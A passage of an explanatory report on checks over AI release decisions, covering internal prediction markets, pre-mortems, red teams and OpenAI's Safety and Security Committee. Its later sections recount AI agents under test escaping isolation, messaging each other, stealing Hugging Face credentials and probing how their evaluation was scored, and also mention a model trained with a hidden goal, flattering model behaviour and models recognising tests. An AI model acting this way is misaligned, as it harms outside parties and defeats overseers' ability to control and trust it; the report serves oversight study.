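People who sat near each other also bet alike. If a colleague ten feet away had bet on an outcome, an employee was 12% to 20% more likely to take the same side. People on different floors of one building agreed no more than people in different cities. Google's staff changed desks about every 90 days, so Cowgill and colleagues could test whether like-minded people had been seated together. Employees' bets matched those of their current and recent neighbours but not those of people they would sit beside three months later, so the neighbours were probably influencing each other. Ten forecasts from a safety team that shares a room may therefore contain much less information than ten independent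 ones.

### Why the bias shrank

By the end of the period, the optimism at Google had essentially disappeared. Cowgill and Zitzewitz say this happened because traders who had done well bet against the optimists and kept making money, while traders who did badly tended to stop trading. Everyone received the same amount of play money at the start of each quarter, so the successful traders could not dominate the prices by building up a fortune.

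Bad luck is a less likely explanation for the early bias. Google's share price more than tripled over the period, and most of the rise came in 2005, when employees' bets were most overoptimistic.

The correction depended on two conditions that AI developers may find hard to reproduce. Google had many knowledgeable employees outside the project who could profit by betting against its team's optimism, and they learned every quarter whether they had been right. A developer that lets only a small group see its most worrying test results has fewer people who can correct that group, and disasters are too rare for anyone to learn much about forecasting them.

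Firm X's markets showed almost no bias from the beginning. The firm had few traders, but they averaged 220 trades each. However, nearly all the questions were about events outside the company, such as the unemployment rate, and employees had no project of their own to defend.

### What anonymity contributed

Google's traders did not know each other's identities. As a result, "nobody has any incentive to kiss up", Cowgill told IT Business in *Google searches for way to improve business decisions*. In one case the price suggested that a project was behind schedule, and a manager who looked into it found technical problems.

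In another case, Google had set a goal of hiring a senior executive in six consecutive quarters and missed it each time. Employees had bet heavily against the goal. A Google leader joked at a staff meeting about the "lack of brown-nosing" and announced changes to the plans for the team and the kind of candidate Google was looking for. Google met the goal that quarter. This is close to a documented case of a market changing a decision, although after six failures Google might have changed its plans anyway.

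Anonymity addresses the fear of speaking up, much as NASA's confidential reporting system does for pilots. It does little about motivated reasoning, because someone who sincerely believes a project will finish on time will bet that way with or without anonymity. Nobody ran the same questions under both conditions, so the separate effect of anonymity is unknown. Google could still link each trade to an employee's desk, although the outside researchers saw only identification numbers. If a company restricts a market to a few dozen people, colleagues might also guess who is betting against a launch.

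### Why most companies dropped their markets

Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers shut down or restricted a market after its prices pointed to problems with a project. One of those projects became a well-known debacle. The managers may have disliked a measure that made them look bad before the results were in. They may also have known about the problems already and not wanted to discourage the staff.

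There are also less suspicious reasons. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, said the company most wanted probabilities for matters so sensitive that everyone who saw the price would become an insider under securities law. For that reason, Google ran no markets on advertising revenue. A price showing a 10% chance that a new model would cause serious harm would be at least as sensitive.

Yagudin and colleagues think upkeep and the difficulty of writing useful questions also contributed, though they are unsure how much each reason matters. A question has to be precise enough to settle, interesting enough to attract traders and relevant to a decision managers have not yet made. Markets often depended on a few enthusiasts. Hewlett-Packard's market seems to have ended along with the company's collaboration with academics, and Google's first market ended after its main advocates left.

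Some executives reject prediction markets because they trust their own judgment more. Overcoming Bias' *Hail Jeffrey Wernick* describes an investor who offered founders about 25% better terms if they adopted several governance practices, including prediction markets. The founders sometimes accepted the other practices but always refused prediction markets for this reason, even though people that confident most need their forecasts checked.

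Ford said in 2011 that trading in its feature markets had helped it decide against a built-in bike carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner. Those markets were too optimistic, which made a low price more convincing. An AI developer could similarly take a pessimistic forecast from its own product team more seriously than an optimistic one.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to assign markets at random to only some of Google's goals, to test whether the markets changed results. They gave up because there were too few goals to detect any plausible effect.

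### Bets on a catastrophe

The questions in Google's and Ford's markets were answered within weeks or months, and someone could pay the winners. Neither condition is certain to hold for a market on a severe AI accident. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a market can pay out only on events that people can observe. People may never be able to observe whether a particular release made a catastrophe more likely.

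A developer could instead ask traders whether a model will cause serious harm if the company releases it, and refund all bets if the company does not release it. But the market price would not measure the effect of releasing the model, because the company will probably release it only if the remaining tests look good, and traders will take that into account. The price of a bet on harm could therefore be low even if releasing the model today would be dangerous.

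The price also understates the chance of a disaster that could prevent payment. Suppose employees think a disaster has a 10% chance of happening within a year, and expect that in half of such cases nobody would be left to pay them. A contract that promises 100 if the disaster happens is then worth 5, so its price would imply a 5% chance. If the disaster would kill everyone, the contract is worth nothing, however likely traders think the disaster is.

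Long waits can instead leave the price of an unlikely disaster too high. Suppose a $1 contract on a disaster within ten years trades at 3%, and a trader knows that 1% is correct. Betting against the disaster costs 97 cents and returns 99 cents on average, a gain of about 2% over the decade. Most savings accounts pay more, so a trader using real money has little reason to correct the price. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes this as a general problem for bets on distant events. Play money avoids the lost interest, but few employees will put much effort into a bet that pays off after they have left the company.

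Traders can also influence the outcomes they bet on. An engineer who has bet that a project will be late can delay it, and in principle someone could profit by causing a safety incident. Google's prizes were only $25 to $100 per active trader each quarter, too little to tempt many people into sabotage.

A manager could more easily manipulate the price. Suppose the true chance of a serious incident and the market price are both 20%. Under the logarithmic rule with a liquidity of 100, a manager who wants a launch can push the price down to 5% at an average loss of only 14 units of play money. Other traders could profit by pushing it back up, but only if the company lets them trade and they know enough to see that the price is wrong.

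### Questions that settle sooner

Ford faced a mild version of the waiting problem, since it would take years to learn whether customers liked a new feature. It asked traders to predict the reaction of a focus group instead. An AI developer could ask:

- Will AISI find that the new model attacks outsiders in simulations more often than the previous one did?
- Will an outside red team get past the model's safeguards within 30 days of release?
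- Will the company have to report a serious safety incident within six months?

The first question could be answered before release, while the answer can still affect the decision. The third is easier to manipulate because the company partly controls which incidents it discovers and reports. Someone outside the product team should settle all the questions.

Even a perfect forecast of a short-term result is useful only if that result is related to the danger. A model might pass every simulation because it recognises them. Traders who expected this would correctly bet that it would pass, and the market price would accurately predict the test result but be misleading as a measure of the danger.

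After about two weeks, Ford changed its feature markets to pay out according to their own final price instead of the focus group's reaction. Paying out this way avoids waiting for an outside result, but it also removes the check on shared mistakes. If everyone overestimates a feature, a trader can make money by predicting that the others will continue to do so. A developer that settled its risk questions by a later vote of its own staff would have the same problem.

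### Outsiders who underestimated AI

Forecasters with no stake in a company are not necessarily more accurate than its leaders. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

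Some of the forecasts were far off. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems around 2054. A mathematics institute offers $1 million for solving each of those problems, and OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them in September 2026.

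Someone who underestimates what a model can do will probably underestimate the harm it can cause, so a developer cannot correct its risk assessment just by giving more weight to outsiders. But the leaders' record on capabilities is weak evidence that they judge danger well. They benefit when investors believe in rapid progress and lose when regulators believe the technology is dangerous, so they have an incentive to overstate progress and understate danger.

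Todd's comparison also covers a single period in which one trend surprised nearly everyone. Many of the predictions failed for the same reason, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent predictions would. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) appears less favorable to company leaders. Of the five prominent forecasts it had settled by August, it marked four as missed, including ones by Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The two tallies are easy to reconcile, because pass-or-fail grading treats a forecast that came true a few months late the same as one that never will.

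### Forecasting inside AI developers

Google, now a frontier AI developer, started a second internal market in 2020. Google Cloud reported that the market had collected more than 175,000 predictions from over 10,000 employees. But the employees who spoke to Astral Codex Ten saw no evidence that executives paid much attention to it when making decisions. Its most popular use seems to have been guessing when staff would have to return to the office.

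There seems to be no public record of a frontier AI developer using a market to decide whether to release a model, or publishing its employees' forecasts of harm from a model. OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information on outside prediction markets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI's policy forbids using such information for personal gain. The ban is reasonable, but it means that public prices probably don't reflect what the best-informed people know.

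A developer could collect forecasts without a market. Each employee would privately write down a probability before discussing the question with colleagues, and the company would later score the answers with the same logarithmic rule. Someone who gave an event a 20% chance would score ln 0.20, or −1.6, if it happened, and someone who gave it 5% would score −3.0. This method needs no trading software and works with a few dozen people. Dan Schwarz, who created Google's 2020 market, told Collier in *Behind the scenes* that he thinks Metaculus, a public forecasting site without betting, is more accurate than prediction markets, though he could not prove it with his data. He also said that even the best forecasts about the future of AI are not much better than chance.

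AI systems could cheaply provide another set of forecasts. Alexander reports that they now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but these systems too have underestimated AI progress. A developer that used its own model to forecast that model's risks would also have to consider whether the forecasts were honest.

The most useful comparison would be between forecasters with different stakes in the release. If product staff, safety staff and outsiders all forecast the same test results before every release, the company could see which group was usually too optimistic and by how much. It would need dozens of forecasts with known outcomes to distinguish bias from bad luck, and the findings would apply only to the kinds of results it had asked about.

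## Pre-mortems and red teams

A forecast that a release has a 20% chance of going badly gives managers little idea of what to fix, so companies use pre-mortems and red teams to look for what could go wrong. In a pre-mortem, a team assumes that its own plan has failed and explains why. A red team is a group assigned to attack a plan or system to find its weaknesses.

### How a pre-mortem works

The psychologist Gary Klein made the method popular. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes these steps:

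1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of, especially those they would normally be too polite to mention.
4. Each person in turn reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, until the team has recorded them all.
5. The project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

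Suppose a developer is about to release an AI agent that works on customers' computer systems. The leader tells the team that six months have passed and the company has withdrawn the agent because it destroyed a hospital's records. The team might produce a list like this:

| Reason for the failure | Check before release | Finding that would delay the release |
|---|---|---|
| The safety tests used a version from before the last round of training | Repeat the tests on the final version | A clearly worse result |
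| The agent behaved well only because it recognised the tests | Examine records of staff using it for real work | Harmful actions that never appeared in the tests |
| The monitoring team could not keep up with the alerts | Run the monitoring for a week at the expected volume | Serious alerts that nobody reads within an hour |
| A tester had doubts but did not know whom to tell | Ask each tester privately whether they would release it | An objection that nobody has answered |

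The last column is an addition to Klein's method. Like the charter of a clinical trial's monitoring committee, it sets the rules before anyone sees the results. Klein leaves the list with the project manager, who often has the most to lose from a delay. A developer could instead give it to someone outside the product team.

In one of Klein's examples, a team was building software for planning military air campaigns. A member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting used the pre-mortem to point out that the program would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it, and the team switched to it. The pre-mortem changed a decision in this case, but Klein invented the method and chose the example.

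### Lower confidence is not better accuracy

Klein's article cites only one experiment. In 1989 Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington asked people to explain an event, and found that those who assumed it was certain gave about 30% more reasons than those who thought it might happen. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the researchers did not assess the quality of these reasons. A longer list may contain more of the true causes or only more guesses. Klein nevertheless wrote that imagining the event "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", and many people have repeated his version.

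Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the pre-mortem by asking 178 students to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. According to Collins, a pre-mortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or its cons alone. The students then proposed solutions, and confidence rose most among those who had done the pre-mortem. Managers who decide on a release after hearing the proposed fixes may therefore have lost much of the caution the pre-mortem produced.

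Nobody carried out the lockdown plan, so the experiment cannot show whether the lower confidence was more realistic. If a team gives every plan a 90% chance of success and only 70% succeed, lowering every forecast to 70% would make the forecasts more accurate, but if 95% succeed, the same change would make them less accurate. The team would be no better at telling which plans will fail in either case.

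Reducing optimism does not necessarily make forecasts more accurate. In an experiment reported in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) paid owners of small American businesses to predict their next three months of sales. Offering $400 for an accurate forecast cut the owners' average optimism by about three quarters, but larger rewards did not significantly reduce the mean squared error. Most of the error came from individual forecasts that were far too high or far too low, and very little came from shared optimism. The researchers also asked some owners to consider a range of outcomes, from lowest to highest, before forecasting. This exercise, which is milder than a pre-mortem, had no measurable effect on accuracy.

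There is better evidence that pre-mortems help people find risks. Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan to fit a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. Compared with teams that brainstormed, teams that did a pre-mortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and were better at finding the serious problems that the planners of a real project had missed.

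### From a list of risks to a different plan

Finding more risks does not always lead people to do more about them. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 people predicted sports results or set themselves goals such as improving their health. Pre-mortems made them less confident but no more likely to act to improve their results. Pre-mortems also made them more inclined to blame a future failure on bad luck and other things outside their control. An AI team could likewise blame its imagined disaster on a criminal or a careless customer, so the leader should insist on causes that the team controls.

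*Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) studied ten teams at the start of year-long projects. On average, each team identified 17.8 reasons its project might fail and almost as many remedies. Many of the reasons involved the game being too complex, but few teams scaled back their designs.

Practitioners are more enthusiastic. James Miller, a former US defence official, led a red team that reviewed military concepts from 2002 to 2007. In an article for the Atlantic Council, a think tank, Miller and Todd Rosenblum (2017) write that in a couple of dozen reviews the sponsors always learned something new from a pre-mortem. But they also warn that participants can use the exercise to weaken a plan, and that news of it may leak. They therefore held pre-mortems in government quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record. Secrecy probably made people franker,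 but without a written record nobody can check later whether the warnings were sound or whether anyone acted on them.

### Assigned critics and real dissenters

A devil's advocate is a person assigned to argue against a proposal, whatever they believe. In a 1990 meta-analysis of experiments on this technique, Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with an expert's recommendation alone. Dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also defends a rival plan, had no clear advantage over the expert's recommendation.

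The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared assigned critics with people who really disagreed. She describes her first experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Participants discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive, without knowing that the other members' messages were scripted. The participants all favoured a low sum, and some met a dissenter who argued for a high one. The dissenter's arguments were always the same, but some participants believed they were sincere, while others knew that the experimenter had asked the dissenter to play devil's advocate. Afterwards, those who thought the dissent was sincere listed thoughts on both sides, while those who knew it was assigned listed more thoughts defending their original view.

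Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, counted the solutions people proposed to a management problem. People proposed more and better solutions with a real dissenter than with any of three kinds of devil's advocate. Asking someone to play devil's advocate removed the benefit even when everyone knew that person believed the argument.

More solutions do not guarantee a better choice, but another experiment measured the quality of choices using a task with a correct answer. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates. Members could identify the best candidate only by combining what each of them knew. Groups that initially agreed on a worse candidate hardly ever chose the best one, while groups that initially disagreed chose the best one more often,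 even if nobody had favoured that candidate at the start.

Schwenk's and Nemeth's results are compatible because Schwenk compared an assigned critic with no critic, whereas Nemeth compared one with a genuine dissenter. A developer should therefore look for employees who already doubt that a model is safe and ask them to make their case, and appoint a devil's advocate only if it cannot find any. Colleagues may come to dislike the employees who dissent. The company may also have nobody to ask if the people with the most serious doubts have already resigned.

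### The Millennium Challenge war game

In the summer of 2002 the US military held its largest war game, Millennium Challenge, to test new ways of fighting. It lasted three weeks, involved 13,500 people and cost $250 million, according to an Army Times article reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008). Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the red team, which played the enemy.

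The red team attacked from commercial ships and by other unconventional means, and defeated the simulated American battle group in ten minutes (National Security Archive, 2024). The organisers then restored the sunken ships and restricted the red team, for example by forbidding it to shoot down aircraft bringing troops ashore. The American side then won. Van Riper complained that the game was "almost entirely scripted" and that the organisers had rigged it to make the new concepts look sound.

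There was a reasonable case for restarting the game, since thousands of people had come to practise and ending it on the first defeat would have wasted most of the money. A simulated defeat also doesn't prove that a real fleet would have lost. But a win under the new restrictions was not evidence that the concepts worked. According to Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*, the command that ran the exercise acknowledged in its own review that it had constrained free play to ensure an American victory.

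The review remained secret for two decades, but it prompted internal concern about the military's vulnerability to simple weapons, and the National Security Archive argues that it foreshadowed the difficulties of the Iraq war. However, Van Riper's team could not make anyone fix a flaw before the next round, and the people whose concepts had failed controlled the rules of the retest.

### Red teams inside AI developers

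Red teams at AI developers are groups of employees who try to discover how a model could cause harm before customers or criminals do. Some test the model's safeguards, while others measure whether it could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or look for signs that it deceives its users. Developers also invite outside testers, who are not part of the red team.

Much of this work happens while a model is still in training. The February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes tests of several successive versions of the model. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team wrote a report on the model's dangerous capabilities, and a separate Alignment Stress-Testing team criticised that report. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the company's safety framework then decided what precautions the model needed.

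Testing just before release can be too late, because a developer's own staff may have been using the model for weeks. In early 2026 Anthropic spent 24 hours testing an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for signs of misalignment before making it widely available to staff. It had not done this with earlier models. A day is very little time to examine a new model, but the test came before the company began to rely on it.

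OpenAI sends its test results to a Safety Advisory Group of employees, who recommend precautions to the company's leaders. The leaders can reject the advice. Google reported in its 2025 model cards for Gemini 2.5 that people outside the development team ran some of the safety tests. The developers received the main findings but not the test questions, so they could not train the model to pass those tests.

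Of the five features of independence, these internal teams are strongest on access. A March 2025 experiment at Anthropic suggests how much access matters. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams that could study the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model much as a customer would, failed. The teams knew there was something to find, so red teams would probably discover hidden goals less often in practice.

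The teams are weaker on the other features. The company appoints and pays them, often partly in shares, and approves what they publish. None of these three developers appears to let its red team block a release on its own authority.

Red teams' findings do lead to repairs. While testing early versions of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic's staff found that the model was far too willing to follow harmful instructions. The company traced this partly to a dataset accidentally left out of training, and largely corrected the problem before release. The remedy was fairly clear, as it was for the security flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

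In April 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the model most people used in ChatGPT. Some of its expert testers said the new version felt slightly off, but automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good, and OpenAI released it. The model flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas, and the company began withdrawing it within days. The testers had not identified flattery as the problem, so managers had to weigh a vague unease against encouraging figures. In May, OpenAI admitted that it had made the wrong call and said it would in future let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the figures looked good.

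### Attacking the argument for safety

A red team may fail to make a model misbehave even when the developer's argument for releasing it is unsound. Suppose testers give a model 1,000 tasks and it never takes a harmful action. If those tasks were a random sample of real use, the developer could be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful actions was below about 0.3%. A model that performs a million tasks a day could still take up to about 3,000 harmful actions in that time.

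Suppose a developer argues that a model is safe because it did nothing harmful on 1,000 test tasks. Testers who attack the model would look for a task on which it does something harmful. A critic of the argument would ask whether 1,000 tasks are enough, whether they resemble what customers do, and whether the model could tell that they were tests. These questions require different skills from attacking the model, and a team whose managers judge it by the number of faults it finds in models has little reason to ask them.

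Anthropic set up its Alignment Stress-Testing team partly to criticize the company's own safety arguments. In October 2025 the company published a report arguing that its models posed a very low risk of sabotage, along with the team's review of it. Outsiders could therefore compare the company's argument with an internal critique, which system cards seldom allow.

The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows where such criticism is useful. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could be developed within three months into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Five initially gave answers that suggested it could. Anthropic contacted all five, partly because some of their other answers seemed inconsistent, and concluded that each had either misunderstood the threshold or lowered their estimate of the model's abilities on reflection. It then reported that none of the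 16 believed the model could do the job.

The five may well have been mistaken. But Anthropic reported no similar follow-up with the other 11, some of whom might also have changed their minds. Checking only the unwelcome answers can turn a divided survey into a unanimous one even if everyone is honest. Students in the mock lawsuit evaluated evidence in a similarly selective way, and they became less biased when they had to list the weaknesses in their own case.

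Anthropic also disclosed that staff working under time pressure had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it, which could let a misaligned model influence its own results. More attacks on the model would not have exposed either problem, because both arose from how the company gathered its evidence.

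## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's testers and red teams can warn that a model is dangerous, but the chief executive decides whether to release it. The Safety and Security Committee, a small group of part-time directors, can then halt the release. The committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company building and selling the models.

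In July 2026, nine months after OpenAI guaranteed the committee's powers in agreements with two states, AI agents that the company was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in happened during development, long before the committee normally reviews a model.

### How a release decision moves through OpenAI

The company's main safety framework, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that accelerates its own improvement. A model has "High" capability if it could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could create a new kind of threat. The April 2025 version sets out these steps:

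1. Evaluation teams run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of employees, judges whether the model has reached a threshold. It can ask for deeper tests first, including tests by outsiders.
3. If the model has reached one, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, how well the precautions work and how much risk remains.
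4. The group recommends releasing the model, testing the precautions further or strengthening them.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk.
6. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it.

The Safety Advisory Group depends heavily on the people it advises. OpenAI's leaders appoint its members and its chair, and members serve one-year terms that the leaders can renew. The leaders can also decide without the group, so it cannot delay a launch by withholding its opinion. Members are supposed to keep their recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". They know who will read their advice and roughly what that reader would prefer. According to Tetlock's research, accountability works poorly under those conditions. But members also have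 a second audience, because OpenAI records their reasoning and employees can ask for a summary unless the results are too sensitive.

Most of these checks happen shortly before a release. A model with High capability needs adequate precautions before OpenAI releases it, and only a model with Critical capability needs them during development as well. The framework also covers important agents that OpenAI uses only internally. The company can test an earlier version of a model if it expects severe risks during development, but somebody first has to recognise that the unfinished model might be dangerous.

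### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. It later planned to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and at first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of that business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, reviewed the plan for about a year, and OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

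The California Attorney General (2025) set out the terms in a memorandum with OpenAI:

- The Safety and Security Committee sits in the nonprofit and has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- Its chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend the company's board meetings and receives the safety information that board receives.
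- The company's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The company must supply the staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about how much that is.
- Within a year, at least one other director must serve on the nonprofit's board alone.
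- The company must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

Delaware secured similar commitments on the boards and the committee's powers, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

The committee's power to halt a release that falls below the thresholds is valuable because OpenAI wrote the thresholds. A committee that could only enforce them could not stop a release that posed a danger nobody had anticipated. The agreement therefore makes the committee strong on one of the five features of independence, what an assessor may stop. The committee is much weaker on freedom from the company, because most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board.

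The rule about considering only the mission can restrain a director who knowingly puts profit first, but not a motivated reasoner who wants a launch and will sincerely believe that it is safe and good for humanity. Directors who serve on both boards must also attend annual training on their duties. A warning about bias did not help players in the mock lawsuit, so this training is unlikely to help much either.

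Directors also need staff and investors to accept their decisions. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recounts how OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back in four days. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety. Still, the board had the legal power to remove Altman but could not make the decision last. Staff and investors would probably resist the delay of one model less, because it is a much milder step.

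### Two formal delays

The committee has used this power. Its chair, the machine learning professor Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. Kolter said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had held up models many other times. He also said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of the restructuring, called this encouraging but noted the lack of detail.

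Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the committee changes what OpenAI does. The unplanned delays suggest that OpenAI waits for the committee to finish its review before a launch. If so, members can slow a release by asking a question, without voting against management.

However, Kolter was describing his own committee's work, just as the bank risk committee chairs who said they rarely disagreed with management were describing theirs. The available evidence does not show which models he meant, how long they were delayed, or what OpenAI changed as a result. A delay could be a three-day wait for missing paperwork or three months spent rebuilding a model's safeguards. The lack of pushback could mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that the delays caused them very little trouble.

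### The warnings before the break-in

OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of unreleased models in environments meant to isolate each agent from the others and from the internet. Not For Private Gain compiled the following timeline from OpenAI's accounts and press reports.

| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in separate environments began exchanging messages | A team noticed but did not understand the significance |
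| 27 June | Staff linked suspicious activity to the cybersecurity evaluation | They advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server | OpenAI repaired it, which erased the agents' message board, and resumed the evaluations on 7 July |
| Over a weekend in July | Agents regained access to the internet and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI did not realise for about a week that its models were responsible |
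| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July |

METR investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents had communicated with each other, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have mainly been trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. Not For Private Gain adds that the agents copied private code and stole passwords and other credentials from Hugging Face. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems.

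Models from Anthropic and Meta had also reached other organisations' computers during tests, but in those cases an outside contractor had misconfigured the test environments. OpenAI's agents found and exploited previously unknown flaws in the company's own barriers.

Some of the warnings are easier to recognise in hindsight. A team running thousands of agents sees a lot of strange behaviour, and messages between agents may have looked like a harmless fault in May. The decision to resume on 7 July is much harder to defend. OpenAI's staff had already connected suspicious activity to this evaluation, and the agents had since crashed a server. The company also admitted that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning, which might have revealed what the agents were doing, did not run on the evaluations involved.

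The advice that stopping "was not required" also reversed the burden of proof, much as NASA's managers did over the foam that hit Columbia. Nothing public shows that OpenAI's staff felt commercial pressure to continue, and they may have just misread the evidence. Not For Private Gain's account attributes the June advice to OpenAI's responders but does not identify who approved the July restart.

### What the committee could have known

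It is also unclear whether anybody told the Safety and Security Committee about these warnings before the attack. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the company's investigation. The committee already had authority to intervene, because the agreement with California covers model development as well as release.

Lack of information was probably the bigger obstacle. The committee's chair is entitled to whatever safety information the company's board receives, but managers are unlikely to tell the board about an anomaly they consider minor. The committee can demand more information, but its members have to know what to ask for. A clinical trial's monitoring committee avoids this problem because it receives the results automatically.

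Reviewing the finished model would not have helped. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that incidents like this one arise much earlier in development than the stage at which outsiders usually test a model. Apollo also argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether the company's monitoring covers every use.

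OpenAI has since given outsiders some access to this earlier work. In November 2026 it announced *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, a trial with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Under the terms in Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI examining models during training, testing and internal use. Apollo may publicly describe the limits OpenAI placed on its work. Altman had promised outside researchers access like an employee's, but the trial appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

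The assessors could also help the Safety and Security Committee by reporting serious concerns to it directly. The committee would then hear about a problem even if OpenAI's own staff thought it was minor.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general opened an investigation into the attack, and the state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, the suit alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The June and July warnings make that allegation plausible.

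The lawsuit may also produce better evidence about the committee. Kolter's testimony about the delays became public through Musk's lawsuit, and California could similarly seek internal messages from before the attack. These messages would be more reliable than later recollections because people wrote them without knowing what was about to happen. They might show who approved the restart, what objections those people heard, and whether anyone considered telling the committee.

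In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by campaigners critical of OpenAI.

### Part-time members, missing staff and overlapping boards

Not For Private Gain doubts that part-time directors can oversee OpenAI without staff of their own. It found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to support the committee. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026 and had not appointed a chief executive by September. The agreement requires the company to provide resources, but the contract governing this is secret, so outsiders cannot check whether the committee has asked for help.

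The critics also cite testimony by Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. He described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because Taylor was asked whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, which is not its job. But the committee needs people who can check a technical report on its behalf. Otherwise it has to rely on analysts whose employer wants to launch the model.

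The overlap between the boards is better documented. When Not For Private Gain published its report in September 2026, all of the nonprofit's ten directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two of the six, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined in July and run banks that are OpenAI customers. Taylor's company, Sierra, builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. *OpenAI Report Card* puts Altman's personal stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion.

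These ties create different incentives. A bank that relies on OpenAI's models would suffer if they proved unsafe, so its chief executive has some reason to be cautious. Altman's investments in OpenAI's suppliers are more worrying because those companies earn more as OpenAI grows. The agreement requires most of the company's directors to be independent but lets the company's board decide who qualifies.

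Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that the agreement protects the nonprofit better than OpenAI's earlier proposals did. But she said that for directors who serve on both boards, "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She also said that outsiders struggle to judge how well OpenAI is governed because it is required to publish so little.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

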